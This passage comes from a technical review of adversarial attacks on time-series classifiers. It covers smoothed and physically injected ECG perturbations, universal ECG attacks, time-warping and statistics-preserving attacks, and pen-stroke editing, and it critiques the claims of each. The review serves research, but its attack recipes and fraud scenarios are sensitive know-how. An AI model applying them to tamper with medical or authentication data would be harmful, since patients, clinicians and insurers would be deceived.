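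A gradient attack also usually keeps the input close to an original recording. Someone attacking an authentication system often doesn't need this restriction, because nobody looks at the signal before the device unlocks. A random vector or an artificial day of data can look nothing like a real recording, as long as the model accepts it. Staying close to a recording becomes useful when a separate check rejects signals that don't look like human movement.

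Such liveness checks try to verify that a living person is producing the signal. In *GaitSpoofNet*, Mohamed, Salah and colleagues (2026) cite Pistis, a protocol that combines wearable gait authentication with such a check. Their own system uses camera silhouettes and detected spoofing with 98.4% accuracy. However, the "spoofs" were people wearing coats or carrying bags in an existing dataset, and in that test the same people could appear in both the training and validation data. The result is therefore little evidence about deliberate deception, and none about accelerometer signals. They also describe earlier work on generated gait, including an attempt to synthesise a person's walking silhouettes from one photograph, which did not fully capture the person's walk.

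Liveness checks work best against replayed recordings and machines that simulate walking. They can't stop a person who imitates someone else's gait on a treadmill, because that person is alive and really walking. They also can't stop random inputs or a genetic search if the attacker submits features downstream of the check. Blocking random inputs and genetic searches requires proof that the features came from the device's own sensors, along with a limit on failed attempts.

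## Electrocardiograms and perturbations that look natural

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage between electrodes on the skin. Each normal heartbeat produces a small bump called the P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a broader T wave, with a nearly flat line before the next beat. Models classify these traces as normal or as showing an arrhythmia such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Doctors often look at ECGs, unlike the gait signals that phones can use to unlock, so an attacker who wants the model's error to go unnoticed needs a trace that still looks real to a cardiologist.

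Ordinary gradient attacks produce perturbations that don't look natural. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD leaves square waves in a heart trace. Clinicians who compared altered traces with the originals picked out the altered one 95% of the time. The researchers therefore developed an attack that produces smooth perturbations, and also published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

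### Why smoothing afterwards is not enough

Under PGD, neighbouring readings whose loss derivatives keep the same sign all move to the same limit, +ε or −ε, so the perturbation forms a plateau. Where the sign changes, the perturbation can jump by 2ε from one reading to the next. Noise could hide such a jump, but it is easy to see on the flat line between heartbeats.

Smoothing a perturbation after the attack is finished, to make it look more natural, can destroy the attack. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose the perturbation alternates +1, −1, +1, −1 and the weights are ¼, ½, ¼. At a +1, the average is ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0. At a −1 it is also 0, so smoothing removes the pattern except at its ends. The wider filters that Han and colleagues used would shrink the alternating values to about 4% of their original size and reverse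 their signs.

A smooth perturbation of the same size might still have worked. Suppose the loss has derivatives of 0.4 and −0.1 at alternate readings, so the sign method chooses a perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1. This raises the loss by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 per pair of readings without smoothing, but by nothing after smoothing. If the attacker instead adds 1 to every reading, smoothing leaves the perturbation unchanged and the loss rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per pair. To find this perturbation, the optimiser has to account for smoothing during its search.

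Han and colleagues do this by optimising a hidden perturbation, θ, and adding only its smoothed version to the signal:

x' = x + (1/5) · Σ θ ∗ K(sᵢ, σᵢ).

Here ∗ means convolution, the sliding weighted average described above, and K is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to one. The sum runs over five kernels, which are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 readings long, with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 readings respectively. The recordings have 300 readings a second, so the kernels span about 17 to 63 milliseconds.

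At each step, the attack runs the altered signal through the network and computes the gradient with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the derivative for one value of θ is a weighted average of the derivatives at the readings it influences. In the example with weights ¼, ½, ¼, this average is ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.15 at both kinds of reading. Because it is positive, the attack raises both kinds and finds the smooth perturbation.

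The attack clips θ to between −ε and +ε. Because the kernel weights are positive and sum to one, the smoothed perturbation stays within the same limit. Han and colleagues set ε at 10 microvolts (µV), roughly a hundredth of the height of a typical QRS spike. They ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting value for θ, then 40 steps with the smoothing applied.

### What the network and the clinicians decided

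The data came from a 2017 competition on detecting arrhythmia and included 8,528 single-lead recordings, each 9 to about 60 seconds long. A lead is one view of the heart's activity, and watches usually record only one. There were 5,076 normal recordings, 758 with atrial fibrillation, 2,415 with another rhythm and 279 that were too noisy to classify. The target was a 13-layer convolutional network trained on 90% of the recordings. Its accuracy on the three heart rhythms was 88%.

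For atrial fibrillation, the researchers aimed for the label "normal", the error most likely to leave a patient untreated. For the other classes, they accepted any wrong label. The smooth attack changed the label of 74% of the test traces that the network had classified correctly. The researchers don't report how often unsmoothed PGD succeeded within the same limit, so it is unknown how much smoothing lowers the success rate.

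Two clinicians, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then compared the original and altered traces. On average, they put both traces in the same class for 246.5 of 250 pairs. This is good evidence that the perturbations left the diagnosis unchanged, although clinicians are also more likely to give that answer when they see two nearly identical traces together.

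In the second test, the clinicians saw 100 pairs of traces and had to say which trace in each pair was altered. They were right 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. If they recognised some altered traces and guessed the rest, they recognised about 24% of the smooth ones, compared with 90% of those made by PGD.

The electrical specialist identified 65% of the smooth examples, although the preprint calls them indistinguishable from real traces. Someone guessing would do that well in only about two of every thousand tests. The other clinician identified 59%, which someone guessing would reach about 4% of the time. Smoothing therefore made the changes much harder to see but did not completely hide them from an expert. They would be even harder to spot in a clinic, where a doctor has no original for comparison and no reason to expect tampering.

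Han and colleagues also showed that these adversarial examples aren't isolated points. They took one altered trace, added random noise to the perturbation, smoothed it again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 versions. It also misclassified traces made by joining the left part of one version to the right part of another where the two crossed. When they added noise to the rest of their adversarial examples, 87.6% of the attacked traces yielded new adversarial examples. The noise had a standard deviation of half the budget, but the smoothing would reduce that to about 15%. The test therefore covers only fairly small variations.

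In *CPR*, a more recent paper on a defence, Jia and Liao (2025) report that the smooth attack still lowered an undefended network's F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532 on 12-lead recordings.

Han and colleagues suggest that people are not misled by such changes because they rely on coarse features, such as the time between QRS spikes and the shape of the P wave. A perturbation of 10 µV barely affects either. A network may also use fine detail that a cardiologist ignores, and the attacker can change that detail freely.

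### Measuring how natural a perturbation looks

Smoothing with fixed kernels is one way to restrict the shape of a perturbation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, instead gave the optimiser a score for roughness to keep low. They argue that the L2 norm is a poor guide for signals because people judge a curve by its overall shape. Dynamic time warping matches human judgements of similarity better, but a version with usable gradients took about 12 seconds per step on their computers. Their own measure took 0.05 seconds:

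d(δ) = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁).

A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has differences of −0.2 and +0.2 between consecutive readings, so its score is 0.04. One that climbs evenly from −0.1 to +0.1 over 100 readings has identical differences and a score of zero, although its largest value is also 0.1. Chen and colleagues write that only a constant shift scores zero, but any straight slope does too. Slow drift therefore gets a low score, and it resembles the wandering baseline a badly placed electrode produces.

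They attacked a 34-layer residual network on the same competition data, using the Carlini-Wagner method with this score in place of the L2 norm. All the attacks were targeted, and about 99.9% succeeded. The L2 version also succeeded at least 95% of the time for every pair of classes. Neither version had a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so the success rates matter less than how the traces looked. In their example, the L2 attack left small consecutive peaks that a heart could hardly produce, while the smoothness attack kept the original shape.

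To test this more widely, they recruited 57 people without medical training through an online marketplace. Each trial showed an original trace and two altered versions, and the participant chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each set, and the majority choice counted. The smoothness version won 81.34% of the comparisons with the L2 version. A combination of the two scores beat L2 slightly more often, 84% of the time, but lost to pure smoothness in 59.67% of comparisons.

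The survey supports smoothness as a better measure than L2, but it doesn't show whether the changes were invisible, because participants had to choose one of the two traces even if both looked obviously altered.

In a different test, three cardiologists classified 48 shuffled traces, 12 original and 36 altered, without being told which were which. Every cardiologist gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, even when the trace had the unnatural L2 peaks, so agreement on the diagnosis is a weak test of whether a perturbation looks natural. The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but thought instrument noise might have caused them. Most changes were in the low stretches of the trace, while the cardiologists based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks.

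An attacker can benefit when tampering looks like an instrument fault. Chen and colleagues describe a doctor who alters a patient's ECG to get a false diagnosis past an insurer's software, and a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way from a wearable patch to a server. Substituting another patient's ECG would be simpler, but a system that keeps earlier recordings could detect the swap because the shape of a person's heartbeat is distinctive enough to identify them. A small perturbation leaves that shape mostly intact.

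People's judgements depend on the task. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists classified 50 traces, one at a time, as real or computer-generated. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, no better than guessing. Those traces were not attacks, but the result suggests that Han and colleagues' 62% is partly due to having the original for comparison.

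Small changes are harder to see in some other signals than in an ECG. *RobustSeiz* (2026) tests models that detect epileptic seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one example, a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05 raised the predicted probability of a seizure from 0.05 to 0.89 in a window without a seizure, and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.12 in a window with one. The altered traces overlapped the originals almost exactly, even without smoothing. An EEG has no long flat stretches like those between heartbeats in an ECG, so small jumps are probably less conspicuous.

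A change can also look natural because it makes the signal resemble another class. In a survey for *TSFool* (2022), an attack on time series, 65 volunteers compared seven altered series with examples of the original class and of the class the model had wrongly chosen. They judged five to be closer to the original class. For the other two, the model's answer may have been reasonable.

### From software to a real heartbeat

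These attacks altered stored recordings, so the attacker could compute a separate perturbation for each one. Someone who interferes with a measurement in progress can't do this, because the heartbeats haven't happened yet. The perturbation has to work on those future beats wherever it falls in the signal, even after the device's filters have removed part of it.

Chen and colleagues simulated these conditions. They optimised each perturbation to work on average over many random time shifts, and removed the frequencies that ECG devices usually filter out. They then added it to 100 other recordings of the same class, shifting it at random 200 times. For every pair of original and target classes, at least 97% of the attacks succeeded. When they shortened the perturbation from 30 seconds to 5, the success rate fell sharply for most pairs. They also required each perturbation to exceed a minimum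 size so that it would work on other recordings, but they don't report how large it was.

*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) describes the first test with hardware. A journal version, announced in Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, appeared in January 2026. The target model cuts the ECG into single heartbeats and sorts them into five classes with 93.4% accuracy. The researchers computed two perturbations, each shorter than a heartbeat. One was meant to make any beat look like a premature beat from the upper part of the heart, and the other like one from the ventricles, the lower chambers.

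They then added these signals by wire to the ECG of a healthy volunteer during measurement. This is a form of signal injection, which others have done to accelerometers using sound. Each recording lasted two minutes. The researchers made ten recordings for each perturbation, with 40 injections in each recording, and ten with no perturbation.

| Intended label | Largest change, relative to the beat's height | Success in software | Extra beats with that label per 40 injections |
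|---|---|---|---|
| Premature, upper heart | 19% | 65.4% | 4.8 |
| Premature, ventricles | 40% | 56.2% | 3.1 |

The success rate therefore dropped from more than half to about 12% for the first perturbation and 8% for the second. The first result is also less certain, because even without injection the model labelled an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's normal beats as premature beats from the upper heart, compared with 16.4 under attack. Ono and colleagues don't report how much the count varied between recordings. The second result is clearer, since no ventricular beats appeared in the recordings without injection.

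Ono and colleagues attribute part of the loss to hardware noise and part to timing. Their system measured the average interval between beats over five seconds, stretched the perturbation to match and repeated it at that rhythm. Real intervals vary from beat to beat, so the perturbation was often slightly too long or too short.

The perturbation's position within the beat also mattered. The model scales every beat to run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation that lands on the tallest peak changes the scaling of the whole beat. If the peak rises from 1.0 to 1.2, for example, the scaling divides every reading by 1.2, and the network receives a different shape from the one the attacker planned. The researchers had optimised the perturbations for random positions, but that didn't remove this problem.

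Another likely cause is that the software tests used the same public database as the model's training, while the hardware test used a new person and different equipment. The model made many errors on the volunteer's unaltered ECG, which suggests that this change alone made its behaviour less predictable.

Ono and colleagues argue that a few successful attacks could be enough for fraud, because three or four premature beats in a row can justify further treatment. However, if their model's false labels were independent, it would report three false premature beats from the upper heart in a row about once every 29 minutes without an attack, compared with about once every nine minutes under attack. Anyone who relied on this model for billing or treatment would already have a serious problem with false alarms.

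The perturbations were also large enough to see. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist who looked at the ECG would probably become suspicious. They consider hospital staff the most plausible attackers, since staff can reach the device, may know details of the model and may be responsible for checking the trace. A patient can also reach the device, and might want to hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment, but would probably lack access to the model.

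### One perturbation for every patient

Universal perturbations seem to need to be much larger than those computed for a single trace. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) argue that for 12-lead ECGs, a universal perturbation of 10 µV, the limit Han and colleagues used, fails because heartbeats differ too much between patients. Their attack allows changes 10 times as large (100 µV) in the limb leads and one chest lead, V1, and 20 times as large (200 µV) in the other five chest leads.

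The linear model of an attack helps explain the difference. An attacker altering a single trace can push every reading in the direction that raises the loss, but when the same perturbation must work for many patients, the best direction for a given reading differs between traces. Suppose raising a reading increases the loss for 55% of patients and lowers it by the same amount for 45%. The average effect is then only a tenth of the effect on one patient, so the attacker needs ten times the change for the same average increase in loss.

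However, Jia and Liao don't report a success rate for a universal perturbation of 10 µV. They varied the limit on five chest leads from 20 to 600 µV and kept the limit on the other leads at 100 µV, so even the smallest setting was well above 10 µV overall. Ono and colleagues' results support the general point. Their perturbations also had to work on unseen heartbeats, and reached 19% and 40% of a beat's height, or 190 and 400 µV for a beat 1 mV high.

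The SCAR attack goes through the training data and updates one shared perturbation. Before each update, it removes frequencies above 15 Hz from the gradient and smooths the rest over 50 milliseconds. Jia and Liao compared this with a universal version of DeepFool, whose perturbation had the same size limit but was filtered only after it was computed. The table gives the percentage of traces whose label changed.

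| Data | Target network | Filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Convolutional (source) | 80.27 | 82.46 |
| Same dataset | Residual | 16.60 | 58.09 |
| Same dataset | Convolutional transformer | 34.78 | 30.95 |
| CPSC2018 | Convolutional | 25.26 | 29.20 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | Convolutional | 31.12 | 35.38 |

On the source network, filtering the perturbation afterwards worked almost as well as smoothing it during the computation. The alternating pattern that vanishes completely is therefore an extreme case, and a large perturbation can contain enough slow variation to survive a filter. SCAR had a large advantage only against the residual network, and the filtered perturbation fooled the transformer slightly more often than SCAR did. The two attacks also use different optimisation methods, so the order of smoothing may not explain the whole gap. On other datasets, both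 attacks fooled the target only about a quarter to a third of the time, a modest result for a perturbation meant to work on everyone.

Clinicians can see the SCAR perturbation, but Jia and Liao want them to mistake it for disease. Of the successful attacks, 90.2% made the network diagnose a heart attack. Jia and Liao attribute this to a raised ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave), a classic sign of a heart attack. They report that cardiologists judged changes of up to 200 µV in the chest leads to be consistent with a plausible disease and free of visible artefacts. But they don't give the number of cardiologists or traces, or any error rate, so this result can't be compared with Han and colleagues' 62%.

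If the altered trace really shows a raised ST segment, the network probably did not make a mistake. Doctors commonly treat an elevation of about 100 µV in most leads as a warning sign, with a higher threshold in some chest leads, so SCAR's limits allow a change large enough for a doctor to act on. The patient is still healthy, but the trace no longer shows this. Such a change is closer to forging a medical record than to exploiting a flaw in the model, because even a perfect classifier of ECG shapes would give the same wrong diagnosis.

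It is also unclear how one fixed perturbation could raise the ST segment in every patient. Heart rates differ, and a recording can start at any point in a beat, so a bump that falls on one patient's ST segment would fall on another's P wave. Jia and Liao illustrate the effect with an example trace but don't describe aligning the perturbation with each patient's heartbeats. Measuring the ST segments of many altered traces would show whether their explanation holds.

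Jia and Liao add that removing frequencies above 5 Hz instead makes the perturbation visually indistinguishable from the original signal, but they don't report a success rate or a viewing test for that version.

Smoothness also doesn't guarantee a waveform that a heart could produce. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes a method that keeps Han and colleagues' smoothing but applies the perturbation to a compressed representation of the ECG. A decoder trained on ECGs then turns the result back into a signal, so the signal stays closer to plausible heartbeats.

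An attacker may not need to alter the waveform. *ConformalShift* (2026) presents an attack on an ECG monitor that adapts its decisions as delayed feedback on earlier events arrives. The attack changes only the order of genuine earlier events, which can stop the monitor from catching a later ventricular event that its classifier alone would miss. Every heartbeat in the record is real, so a cardiologist will find nothing wrong in the waveforms.

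## Attacks that warp time or preserve a signal's statistics

Norms such as L2 and L∞ compare two signals one reading at a time, so a step that arrives slightly late counts as a large change. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 contain the same peak one reading apart. Their L2 distance is √2 and their L∞ distance is 1, the same as if the peak had been removed and an unrelated one of the same height added at another reading.

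### Comparing signals after stretching time

Dynamic time warping aligns two series before comparing them. An alignment path is a list of pairs (i, j) that match reading i of one series with reading j of the other. The path starts with the first reading of each series, ends with the last reading of each, and moves forward by one reading in either or both series at each step. It can therefore match one reading with several, but it can't skip any or go back. The warping distance is the smallest total difference between matched readings over all such paths.

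Trying every path would take far too long, so the standard method fills in a table:

C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min(C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)).

Each entry is the lowest cost of aligning the first i readings of x with the first j readings of z. The first entry is simply |x₁ − z₁|, and the minimum ignores positions outside the table. With x = 0, 0, 1, 0 down the side and z = 0, 1, 0, 0 across the top, the table is:

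| x \ z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row and second column correspond to the two peaks. Their difference is 0 and the smallest neighbouring entry, diagonally above, is 0, so this entry is also 0. The bottom right entry is the warping distance, which is 0 too. The path with the smallest total difference matches the first two zeros of x with the first zero of z, then peak with peak, then the last zero of x with the last two zeros of z.

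This freedom can also hide real differences. The series 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0 have a warping distance of 0 too, although the peak lasts twice as long in the second. In an ECG, stretching or shrinking the nearly flat line between heartbeats adds almost nothing to the distance, so the distance can fail to reflect the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation.

A common remedy is to limit how far apart in time two matched readings can be. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) limited the gap to four readings in windows of 50. In activity data sampled 50 times a second, that would allow shifts of up to 0.08 seconds.

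### Warping a signal to fool a network

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, introduced DTW-AR, a targeted attack based on this distance. Simply replacing L2 with the warping distance in the Carlini-Wagner attack would require a new table at every gradient step, because the optimal warping path can change whenever the series does. For a series of 128 readings, each table would have 16,384 entries.

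DTW-AR avoids this by fixing a random path P before the attack starts. The attack then adds up the differences only along P, which has at most 255 pairs for two series of 128 readings. If P matches reading 10 of the original with readings 10 and 11 of the altered series, reducing the distance along P moves both altered readings towards the value of the original reading 10. The altered signal then stays near that value for one reading longer.

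The attack uses gradient descent to minimise

max(S_other − S_target, −5) + 0.5 · dist_P(x, x') − 0.5 · dist_diag(x, x').

S_target is the network's raw score for the chosen wrong label, and S_other is the highest score among the other labels. The first term stops rewarding the attack once S_target exceeds S_other by 5. The second term keeps the altered series close to the original along P. The third compares the two series reading by reading, along the diagonal of the table, and its minus sign rewards a large difference. This steers the attack towards series that norm-based attacks would miss.

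The warping distance is the minimum over all paths, so it never exceeds the distance along P. The attack relies on this to ensure that an altered series within a given limit along P is also within that limit under warping.

Belkhouja and colleagues make the stronger claim that minimising the distance along a fixed path is equivalent to minimising the warping distance itself, but this is not true in general. Let the original series be 0, 0, 1, 1, and let the path P match its second and third readings with the second altered reading, and its last reading with the last two altered ones. The distance along P is smallest when the altered series is 0, v, 1, 1, for any v between 0 and 1, and it equals v + (1 − v) = 1. With v = 0.5, comparing the series reading by reading gives a distance of 0.5, so P is not the path with the smallest distance. In their runs on a heartbeat dataset, the fixed path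 and the smallest-distance path did converge.

They also prove that, for the same limit, the warping distance allows every altered series that the squared L2 distance allows, and more. This makes the attack more flexible, but it undermines their argument that warping protects the true label better. If the L2 limit allows a series that belongs to another class, the same warping limit allows it too, and only a smaller limit could exclude it.

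### What the warping attack achieved

The main tests used five multichannel datasets: AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy (wrist acceleration), ERing (finger gestures), Heartbeat (heart sounds) and RacketSports (motion from a smartwatch). With full access to a one-dimensional convolutional network, the attack produced the chosen label for every input and every target. Belkhouja and colleagues also tested the examples on a second convolutional network and on networks trained to resist FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack or small random changes, without querying these networks to make the examples. The attack still worked in most cases, though on some of the archive's other datasets it succeeded no more than half the time.

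The table shows how often the examples produced the chosen label on two other kinds of network, in percent.

| Dataset | LSTM accuracy on clean data | Attack success | Transformer accuracy on clean data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26 | 97 | 22 | 95 |
| Epilepsy | 61 | 89 | 61 | 85 |
| ERing | 74 | 98 | 38 | 73 |
| Heartbeat | 73 | 65 | 71 | 91 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 91 | 66 | 73 |

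AtrialFibrillation has three classes, so both networks did worse than guessing on it, and fooling them shows little about the attack. The other results are still much better than the targeted transfer that Sah and Ghasemzadeh found in activity recognition, where examples usually failed on models trained on other people or datasets. Here all the networks were trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier. The algorithm also minimises the warping distance without capping it, so a difficult input may be changed more.

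Training on PGD examples helped only a little. On Epilepsy, it lowered the attack's success against the LSTM from 89% to 75%.

Liu and colleagues later ran the attack on anomaly-detection networks instead of classifiers, with a fixed warping limit of 1.0. One detector's F1 score fell from 0.896 to 0.694 on spacecraft data and from 0.682 to 0.084 on a UCR series, so the attack can seriously degrade detectors even within a set limit.

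### Keeping the mean and deviation

TSA-STAT, the second attack from the same group, limits how much a signal's summary statistics may change. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) reason that analysts often describe a time series by such statistics instead of its raw values. The attack keeps each channel's mean, standard deviation, root mean square and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are) close to the original. The root mean square is redundant because the mean and standard deviation determine it.

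The attack changes the signal with a polynomial:

x'(t) = a₀(t) + a₁(t) · x(t) + a₂(t) · x(t)².

Each position t in the window has its own coefficients. Gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the sum of two losses, one for missing the target label and one for changing the statistics. In the tests, polynomials of degree 1 or 2 fooled networks more often than a plain added signal, and degrees of 3 or more did little better.

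For a single window, an additive perturbation can produce any altered series, because the perturbation is just the altered series minus the original. Belkhouja and Doppa's proof that polynomials can reach altered series that additive perturbations can't therefore can't hold for a single window. A polynomial helps when the attacker reuses the same coefficients on many windows. For example, with a₀ = 0.1 and a₁ = 0.8, a reading of 1.0 falls to 0.9 while a reading of 0.2 rises to 0.26, and no single added constant could do both.

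In the universal form of the attack, the attacker goes through a set of windows, skips those the network already assigns to the target class, and uses each of the others to update the coefficients of the polynomial for its predicted class. This produces one polynomial for each pair of predicted and target classes. The attacker can then use these on new windows without computing more gradients.

Two of the nine datasets in the experiments recorded phone motion. WISDM has three channels and six activities, and HAPT has six channels and 12 classes covering activities and changes of posture. On both, the attack produced the chosen label at least 70% of the time in most settings. Without queries to the target, it succeeded against an LSTM 50% of the time on WISDM, 37% on HAPT and 5.7% on a dataset of pen movements.

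### Statistics that ignore order, and a certificate that promises too much

None of the chosen statistics depends on the order of the readings. An attacker could randomly shuffle the readings in a window of walking data without changing any of these statistics, but the movement would become unrecognisable. In a less extreme example, two sine waves of the same height, one repeating once a second and the other twice a second, have the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis over whole cycles, but they describe very different movements.

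Belkhouja and Doppa's original list of candidate statistics included autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself and so depends on order. They chose the final set by testing which statistics the optimiser could keep close to their original values, and they didn't include autocorrelation. That test identifies limits that are convenient for the attack, but it doesn't establish whether they preserve an activity.

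They also offer a certificate, a calculated bound within which the network's answer should not change. The procedure adds random noise to a window thousands of times, once with an average of zero and once with a chosen offset on each channel. If the most common label differs between the two, it declines to certify. If the offset noise always gives the same label, the size of the offset becomes the bound δ. Otherwise

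δ² = max over α ≠ 1 of (2 / (α · V)) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M)),

where M = (½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)), p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels under the offset noise, and V is the sum of the entries in the noise's covariance matrix. Two further steps aim to extend the bound from the mean to the other statistics.

The claimed guarantee is that the network gives the same label to any altered series whose channel means differ from the original's by at most δ. This can't hold, because researchers often scale series to zero mean, and the network would then have to give all of them the same label. The noise tests can support at most a narrower claim about which label the network gives most often under noise when someone adds a constant offset to each channel.

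The formula also seems to get the effect of noise backwards. It comes from a measure of how different two bell curves are. When both curves widen, they overlap more, so an offset is harder to detect and the bound should grow. The formula has V in the denominator, so the bound shrinks instead. For one channel with a noise variance of 0.1, the bound is ten times too large. Belkhouja and Doppa report that about 28% of WISDM windows have a bound of at least 1, but because of these problems, that figure is not good evidence of robustness.

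### Editing handwriting in time

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) changes the timing of pen strokes. Online handwriting recognition takes the path of the pen tip as input, in the form of a series of coordinates. Perturbing the coordinates makes the lines visibly shaky, so this attack inserts and deletes points instead.

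The attacker first estimates how strongly each point supports the correct label, using a convolutional network's internal activations and their gradients. The attack then inserts a new point midway between the two neighbouring points that matter least and deletes the point that matters most, excluding the endpoints, so the series keeps its length. It repeats these steps until the label changes or it reaches its maximum number of rounds. An inserted point lies on the existing line, but a deletion can cut off a corner of the drawn character. Every point between the two edits shifts by one position in the series, so a distance computed reading by reading can be large even when the character barely changes.

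The table gives recognition accuracy in percent after several attacks. The attacker computed each example on the source network and tried it once on the transformer, with no feedback. The last additive attack smooths its gradients along the time axis to improve transfer.

| Attack | Digits: source network | Digits: transformer | Chinese: source network | Chinese: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
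| None | 98.9 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7 | 97.1 | 0.7 | 93.0 |
| BIM | 10.9 | 91.3 | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| Smoothed momentum | 67.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| Temporal editing | 25.5 | 68.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |

The editing attack was weaker than Carlini-Wagner on the source network but transferred much better. Part of its lead on the 3,755 Chinese characters may come from the additive attacks' smaller budget, which was 0.03 there compared with 0.1 for the digits.

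To measure visible damage, Tamura and colleagues drew the characters as small images and compared them using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. For capital letters, the editing attack scored 0.81, while the additive attacks with a fixed budget scored between 0.47 and 0.53. Choosing points by the size of the loss gradient raised the editing attack's similarity on digits from 0.75 to 0.85, but the source network still recognised 64.6% of the altered digits. Some of the attack's strength therefore comes from changing the shape more.

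### Does the true label survive?

All three attacks rest on the assumption that their changes leave the true label intact, but none of the papers reports asking people to check. Tamura and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, although their attack is the easiest to check, since anyone who can read digits could do it. Some altered characters would surely still be read correctly, such as those that needed only one insertion and one deletion, but others are less certain. The attack often made the model classify a 9 as a 1 or a 7, and its deletions tend to cluster. If they remove most of the loop of a 9, a person might also read what remains as a 1 or a 7.

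The evidence for the other two attacks consists mainly of plots and training results. Belkhouja and Doppa show two-dimensional maps in which their altered series lie closer to the originals than PGD's do. Each map contains only one original class, so it can't show whether an altered series has moved towards its target class. Belkhouja and colleagues show that classes separate better under warping than under L2, but they use simulated curves that differ clearly in shape.

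By their own figures, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the warping distance was wrong 44% of the time on Epilepsy and 25% on RacketSports, while their convolutional network was wrong 5% and 14% of the time. A better implementation might be more accurate, but closeness under this version of the distance was clearly not enough to establish which movement a person had made.

Both papers also argue that training on wrongly labeled series would lower a network's accuracy on clean data. Training on DTW-AR examples raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on the Heartbeat dataset, and training on TSA-STAT examples raised it from 90% to 97% on a set of simulated curves. Training on examples from norm-based attacks lowered accuracy on some datasets. However, adversarial training can lower accuracy even when every label is right, and more varied training data can raise it despite a few wrong labels.

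After training on DTW-AR examples, the AtrialFibrillation network correctly classified 82% of altered test series but only 42% of clean ones. The Heartbeat network correctly classified 96% and 75%. The altered series must contain clues to the right answer that the originals lack, probably traces of the attack itself, and the networks seem to have learned to use them.

A viewing test like the ones clinicians did for ECGs would be difficult with accelerometer data. The annotators of *CAPTURE-24* had to agree closely with a reference set before labeling recordings, but they used wearable-camera images and sleep diaries rather than the acceleration traces. *Are Accelerometers for Activity Recognition a Dead-end?* (2020) argues that such traces lack the context needed to identify many activities. People looking at a plot might be able to tell walking from sitting, but they would probably struggle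 to tell walking from climbing stairs.

A useful test for an adversarial example is whether the altered trace is still better evidence of walking than of the activity the attacker wants the model to predict. It isn't enough that the person was walking when the recording was made, because by that standard swapping in a recording of someone sitting would also count.

No single distance answers this for every signal:

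| Change | Largest change to one reading | Warping distance | Summary statistics | Same activity or diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step arrives slightly late | Large | Near zero | Almost unchanged | Yes |
| A seated person's phone tilts six degrees | About 0.1 g | Adds up over the window | Mean shifts | Yes |
| Heartbeats become irregular | Large | Can be near zero | Almost unchanged | No |
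| Readings are in random order | Large | Usually large | Unchanged | No |

Surveys can help where people know what to look for. In a second survey for *TSFool*, the same volunteers compared its altered heartbeats with PGD's, and 87% of their votes went to TSFool's as the better fit to the original class. TSFool's heartbeats were also closer to the originals by a distance that allows for warping, averaging 0.64 against 1.17 for PGD's. But TSFool's changes are generally much smaller by ordinary measures too, so the survey doesn't show which distance matches people's judgement.

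For accelerometers, real recordings could replace human judges. Researchers could record many people walking at different speeds, with the phone in slightly different positions, and do the same for the target activity. An altered walking window would still count as walking if it were about as close to real walking windows as those are to one another, and clearly farther from windows of the target activity. The comparison would have to limit time shifts and account for the order of readings, or it would have the same weaknesses as the attacks it was meant to check.

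## Live streams read through overlapping windows

Nearly all the attacks described so far alter a stored window, which the attacker can read in full first. An attacker tampering with a live stream must alter each reading before the later ones exist, as Ono and colleagues had to when they injected signals into a volunteer's ECG. The model also cuts the stream into overlapping windows, so the same altered reading appears in more than one window, at a different position in each.

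An attacker who controls the software just before the model faces neither constraint, because that software has the complete window and can alter each window separately.

### Acting before the signal arrives

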